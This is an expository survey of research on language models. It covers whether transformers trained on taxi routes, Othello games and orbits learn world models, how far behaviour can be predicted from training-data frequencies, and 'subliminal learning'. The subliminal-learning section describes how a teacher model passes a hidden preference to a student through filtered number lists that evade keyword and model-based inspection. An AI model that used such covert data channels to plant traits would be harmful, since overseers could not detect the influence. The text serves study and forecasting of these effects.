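| Training routes | Same-place test passed | Valid routes without detours | With 10% random detours | With 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

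Detours mainly caused failures in the models trained on efficient routes. More data of the same kind didn't help. The traffic model was trained on 14 times as much text as the first model and did no better. Random walks probably helped because they showed the model what happens after an inefficient turn.

The researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, the best of the three. Whenever a route included an impossible turn, their program added a false street chosen to fit as much of the rest of the route as possible. The map had streets that ran in the wrong direction for their labels and crossed over other streets. When the researchers instead drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate, it looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model lacked the right map and was not just making occasional mistakes.

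### The map inside the model

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same random-walk model's internal states and reached a different conclusion. The paper found an accurate map, and attributes the impossible turns to the model losing track of its position. This could also explain why the drawn map looked so bad. Once the model has lost track, it continues with directions for some other intersection, so the drawing program has to add a nonexistent street to get there. By contrast, after a random mistake in a correct route, the remaining directions still fit the true position.

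To find the map, they averaged the model's internal states at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. Comparing the model's state with these averages identified its current position on new routes 99.7 per cent of the time. They then subtracted the current intersection's vector from the model's state and added another intersection's vector. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the model's next turn was the one that led to the destination from the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they used the vectors of random intersections.

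The evidence for streets is slightly weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and gave the model a turn, the vector for the correct next intersection increased most for 76.6 per cent of streets. A linear probe found the correct next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases.

The model loses track of its position because it stores 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap. When a route is already long but its destination is still far away, the signal for the current position becomes weak, and the vector for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in the training distribution met these conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in the routes for the map test.

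Continually adding the vector for the correct position reduced the share of routes with an impossible turn from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. But it raised the same-place score only from 52 to 69 per cent, and success with frequent detours only from 63 to 72 per cent. Either the correction was incomplete or the model has other problems.

The same-place test is also very strict. If every continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the two routes the same lowered the score from 98 to 17 per cent. A low score therefore often reflects the difficulty of the remaining journey rather than a failure to recognise that two routes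 have reached the same place.

This defence doesn't apply to the models trained on efficient routes. The researchers could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in those two models, against 99.6 per cent in the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues had earlier read the current intersection correctly from the same two models more than 90 per cent of the time, but they used a different probe and averaged over all positions. For streets, the linear probe's accuracy was 24 and 12 per cent.

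These models may not have needed to learn the whole map. A perfect model of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal but inefficient turns, so it would lose points on any test that requires it to allow every legal route. That doesn't explain low scores on the same-place test, however, because the shortest route onward doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived.

Changing the training objective can improve the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also train the transformer so that a small added network can predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that, with perfect training, each state becomes a belief state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models trained on random walks, this method raised the probe's accuracy on streets from 82 to 95 per cent, but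 raised success with detours only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

### Othello boards

The best-known evidence for an internal model of this kind comes from Othello, a game in which players place disks on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves that never showed the board. A nonlinear probe could read the position of the disks from the transformer's internal states, although linear probes did badly. When the researchers changed the board position represented in those states, the model's predicted moves changed.

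Later work found that a linear probe was enough. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the deeper layers encode whether the disk on each occupied square belongs to the player about to move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all learned similar features of the board.

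A short program given the rules can always work out the right board from a list of moves. The models had to infer the rules from games, and how well they did depended on which games they were trained on. Vafa and colleagues applied their same-place test to two of the original models, using different openings that lead to the same position. The model trained on artificially generated games passed 98 per cent of the time, and the one trained on championship games almost never did. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the first model still completed 97 per cent of games legally, and the second only 5 per cent.

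In both the Othello and taxi-route experiments, models learned more about the underlying system from varied and often pointless moves than from skilled play or efficient driving.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could learn a physical law, rather than a map or board game with a limited number of distinct positions. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. When the model predicted a planet's position one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

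The orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a star and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The coordinates are enough to show how the force depends on distance. For a circular orbit with radius r and period T, the acceleration is 4π²r/T². Measuring r and T for several planets around the same star, and fitting a line to their logarithms by least squares, would show that the acceleration falls with the square of the distance.

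To see whether the transformer had learned anything equivalent, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces. They first gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. In five samples the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

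For comparison, they applied a simple nearest-neighbour method to the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law. The five formulas are good evidence that its predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used a different rule for each sample, because a search for short formulas can return a different one each time if none fits well.

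### Objections and replies

Part of the test may have been impossible because the stars were at least 500 times as heavy as the planets. A planet's mass therefore had almost no effect on its orbit, and the coordinates contained very little information about it. The nearest-neighbour method received the masses directly. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance had to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion, and again failed to recover Newton's law. The test in our own solar system also avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces within each orbit.

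Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the coordinates were tokenized. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated vectors. After the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear fit still recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions poorly will also have trouble with distances.

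They trained new transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers, using simpler systems with a single planet. What these models learned depended on how much of the past they could use:

| Positions available | Fit for forces (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. This also gave better long-range predictions than the two-position model did. The original transformer may therefore have had a coherent description of orbits other than the one the researchers tested for.

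This reply is incomplete. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which is one of the inputs. A probe may have needed little computation to get the force from that position, and they don't report the same probe on an untrained network. They also did not fine-tune the two-position model on a new task, so it isn't clear that the model would use the forces in such a task.

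The transformers in all these experiments were small by current standards and trained on one narrow kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered gravity. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without mentioning force, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about what large models can do, and even weaker evidence about the stronger models released since.

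Fine-tuning is also a demanding test of knowledge, since a model could contain the right information and still not use it after a hundred examples of a new task. Vafa and colleagues reply that people want such models for new tasks. But their Othello results show that pre-training can help a lot even when a model does badly on their main test. A transformer trained from scratch to identify which player had more disks was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for one already trained on Othello moves.

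### Accurate predictions and new tasks

Predicting the next move doesn't always require the full state of the game. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the Othello board, many of its wrong boards allowed the same moves as the right ones. They suggest that models group positions with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns usually had similar vectors. The researchers could still tell the individual intersections apart, so a model can group positions by legal moves and still have an accurate map.

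Correct outputs show only that a model has learned enough for situations like those in the test. All three taxi models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but when a few detours were added, one completed every route and another completed 8 per cent. Wrong outputs don't show that the structure is missing either, since the random-walk model made impossible turns despite its accurate map.

Whether a model needs the deeper structure depends on the new task. Knowing a planet's elliptical orbit is enough to predict where the planet will be next year, but predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through its orbit requires knowing how forces change motion.

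## How far behaviour can be predicted from training data

One can sometimes predict a model's behaviour by assuming that it will repeat the frequencies in its training text. OLMo2, for example, used verb tenses in roughly the same proportions as its training corpus. But researchers who trained models on taxi routes and orbits knew exactly what was in the data and still had to run tests to find out what the models had learned.

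Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how much of a transformer's behaviour can be described by counts of word sequences in its training data. To predict what follows "the tired dog", one rule counts the words that followed exactly this phrase in the corpus. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third allows any word in place of "tired". Applying these choices to the last seven tokens gives 378 rules. The best-fitting rule had the same top prediction as the model in 79 per cent of contexts on simple children's stories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia.

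These figures overstate how well anyone could have forecast the model's predictions, because Nguyen chose the rule for each context after seeing them. With hundreds of rules available, some will match by luck. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, since it gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit. The rules fit better in contexts where five training runs, which differed only in the order of the data, gave similar predictions, even in some rare contexts.

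Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one formula for all words instead of choosing a rule for each. They measured the probabilities that 1,418 model checkpoints from different points in training gave to words in ordinary sentences, and compared them with n-gram estimates from the training corpus. The models' probabilities correlated best with single-word frequencies early in training, then with bigram estimates, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models.

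A weighted sum of a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and how close its meaning was to the words before it explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. It did so only early in training, when the models had learned little except which words are common. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half.

The formula explains half the variation with only three numbers, but n-grams from a corpus that the model had not trained on worked almost as well, so it mostly reflects English in general. The training data seem to determine much more than the formula captures. Michaelov and colleagues also trained three different architectures on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher. These models were small and trained only briefly, but the result suggests that the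 best predictor of a model may be another model trained on the same text.

### Changing the frequencies

A correlation between corpus frequencies and a model's behaviour doesn't show that the frequencies cause the behaviour. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests for causation using verbs such as "donate". English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. According to the theory of statistical preemption, people learn this by repeatedly hearing the first form in situations where the second would have worked equally well.

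Guo and colleagues measured the acceptability of a sentence by a model's average surprisal, or loss per word in bits. For verbs that strongly favour one form, the surprisal of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model was 2.41 bits per word higher for the unusual form than for the usual one. For verbs that take both forms, the gap was only 0.33 bits. The frequency of the competing form predicted these gaps much better than the verb's overall frequency did, so predicting behaviour from training data would require knowing which frequency to count.

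They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences in which they had changed how often ten verbs appeared in each form. Before fine-tuning, the gap for these verbs was about 0.9 bits.

| Change in the training sentences | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
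| Control verbs with balanced data | +0.03 |

Other verbs barely changed, which is good evidence that the frequencies caused the shifts. The sizes of the shifts are harder to explain. Guo and colleagues had expected tripling the usual form to have more effect than tripling the unusual one, because preemption depends on an established form blocking the alternative. They concede that the model's original training already favoured the usual form, which might produce the same asymmetry.

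Neither account readily explains why tripling the unusual form had less effect than making the two forms equal. If a verb takes its usual form in two-thirds of cases, tripling the other form raises that form's share to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the two are equal. The frequencies predicted the direction of every change but not which changes would be largest. The experiment also altered a model already trained on English. Training from scratch on altered text, as some earlier studies did, is a stronger test of how models first learn these preferences.

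### Training on right and wrong answers

Behaviour can be predicted more precisely from frequencies when a corpus contradicts itself. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) generated 5,000 mathematical problems and included each one twice in the training text, once with a correct worked answer and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct answer a probability of one half. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another all the wrong answers to each type of problem followed a single false rule.

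Krestnikov scored the models by the correct answer's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer i)],

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. The more common pairwise test only checks whether a model prefers the correct answer to one particular wrong answer.

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent false rule |
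|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The pairwise test exaggerates the preference for correct answers because random errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of the answers are wrong but hasn't memorised which error goes with which problem. With 12 possible errors, the average in this corpus, it would give 50 per cent to the correct answer and about 4 per cent to each error. The correct answer would be more probable than the error in every pairwise comparison, even though the model didn't favour correct answers overall. With greedy decoding, the model would answer every problem correctly, so its output would not show that half of its probability was on wrong answers.

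By the fairer measure, the largest model favoured correct answers by nine points more than simple frequency matching would. The smaller models put a lot of probability on answers that never occurred in training, which lowers their share of correct answers, so their low shares don't show that they preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct share was only 64 per cent for the smallest model, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest.

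None of the models preferred correct answers to those from the consistent false rule. They preferred the correct answer in slightly under 50 per cent of pairs, mainly because the false answers were a little shorter. On answers of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3 per cent. When false answers from a consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs. At four to one, it did so in 90 per cent.

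The one exception was that the largest model gave the correct answer 55.6 per cent of the time when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

Krestnikov expected models to favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but two experiments designed to show this didn't support it. Whether a model can predict the errors seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 55 to 57 per cent when the errors were random, and 43 to 45 per cent when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The models may have moved towards the errors or just become less sure of the right answer, and the saved results don't show which.

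All these balanced corpora have the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so that ratio can't predict how the models will differ. A forecaster would also have to check whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Sometimes even a close reading of the training data gives no hint of its effect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

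1. Researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student, which is a copy of the original model without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. When researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before.

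Students trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction don't acquire the preference, so ordinary fine-tuning on numbers isn't the cause.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why it helps if teacher and student start from the same model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core for one small training step. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step of gradient descent that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

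Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the training examples are about, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs. A student that starts from different parameters has a different matrix, so the dot product can be negative.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will continue in this direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

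The student recognised 55 per cent of digits, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student still learned to match the extra outputs just as well.

Zhang and Chen show that a trait may also fail to transfer. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to match the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits only. In small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the students learned almost none of the confusion, because the digit outputs contained almost no trace of it.

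### What carries the preference

Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies to test whether their order mattered. The preference transferred much less, so they concluded that the transfer depended on the sequences and not on particular numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens.

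Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that order matters much less in some models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random draws from those frequencies. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

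In the Pythia models, a simple histogram contains much of the signal, but it doesn't show that the signal concerns an animal, let alone which one. That link exists only in the models, so an analyst with the lists but no model could measure the pattern precisely without knowing what effect it would have.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, corpora and architectures. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that transfer requires a shared start. A shared start still makes a large difference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8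 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was intermediate in size, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) likewise found that the effect is usually absent when all the weights can change, and that restricting the changes makes it stronger. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary.

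Behaviour also depends on the wording around a question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent without a system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9 per cent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure had a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and failed for more complex ideas, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans.

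### Forecasts made before training

Access to the starting model makes forecasts possible. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal states, and that the student learns a similar vector. They computed such vectors for 16 animals, added each one to the original model, and measured how often the model then named that animal. These frequencies predicted which preferences a student would acquire, with a correlation of 0.75 in a Qwen model. For four animals the vector had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. The method requires knowing the teacher's instruction, so someone with only the number lists couldn't use it.

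In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict behaviour without it. They ran the untrained student over the training examples and averaged its internal states at the last token of each. They then added a multiple of this average to the student's states while it answered questions such as which animal it liked best. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

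| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too low, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of multiples, and a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance which multiple was best. A keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o both predicted no bias, but the researchers had already removed anything that such checks would find, which makes this comparison less informative.

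The effect of training on neutral data explains most of the error for New York. Neutral data reduced the share of answers naming the city to 0.8 per cent, and the biased data produced a slightly higher share. The method correctly predicted the direction of that difference, but it did not predict the much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster reads a description of the model, the dataset and the training settings, then gives a probability that fine-tuning will make a certain kind of harmful answer more common. The test uses 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind, and a change counts only if it is larger than the change that harmless training data cause in the same model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a more open-ended task, in which a language model reads the whole dataset and lists the changes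 in behaviour it expects, including on unrelated prompts.

Forecasting the average loss is easier than forecasting a particular behaviour. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss for the rest of a one-layer transformer's training run. Its average error was 0.045 when it was given the early losses and the training settings, and 0.58 when it was given the early losses alone. Assuming the loss would stay at its last known value gave an error of 1.24. But a good forecast of the loss does little to help predict traits like a fondness for pandas, which barely affect it.

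### Why an absence needs a reference frequency

It is also difficult to infer a model's training from its outputs. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three assistants for stories and practical advice about problems such as a missed deadline or a quarrel. None of the 300 replies solved the problem by supernatural means or unexplained coincidence (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 1.2 per cent). When explicitly asked for examples of such solutions, the assistants gave them 80 to 87 per cent of the time. Shigemura concludes that they had learned this kind of solution but suppressed it, probably because of post-training.

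That conclusion requires knowing how often people use such solutions in comparable writing, which Shigemura didn't measure. Miraculous solutions are rare in advice about deadlines, for example. If people ended one story in a hundred this way, 150 independent stories would include no such ending 22 per cent of the time. The study's 150 stories came from only ten prompts, each repeated five times with each assistant. Because post-training narrows a model's answers, the repeats probably add less information than new prompts would, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

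Shigemura was also the only person who classified the replies, and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. The examples the assistants gave on request show that they can produce supernatural solutions, but not how often the models would have used them without post-training.

A better study would first collect human stories and advice written in response to the same prompts, and count the supernatural solutions in them. If these were common, it would then measure how often the base model produces them, and measure again after each stage of post-training. A sharp drop at one stage would show when the change happened, but not which examples caused it.

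To find the cause, researchers would have to change the data. They could train copies of the same starting model on the original examples, on those examples with the suspected ones removed, and on neutral examples. This would separate the effect of the suspected examples from the effect of further training in general. The copies must start from the same model because the same number lists can give one model a strong preference and leave another almost unchanged. Outsiders can't do this with the three assistants in Shigemura's study, whose base models and training data aren't public, but they could with an open model such as OLMo.
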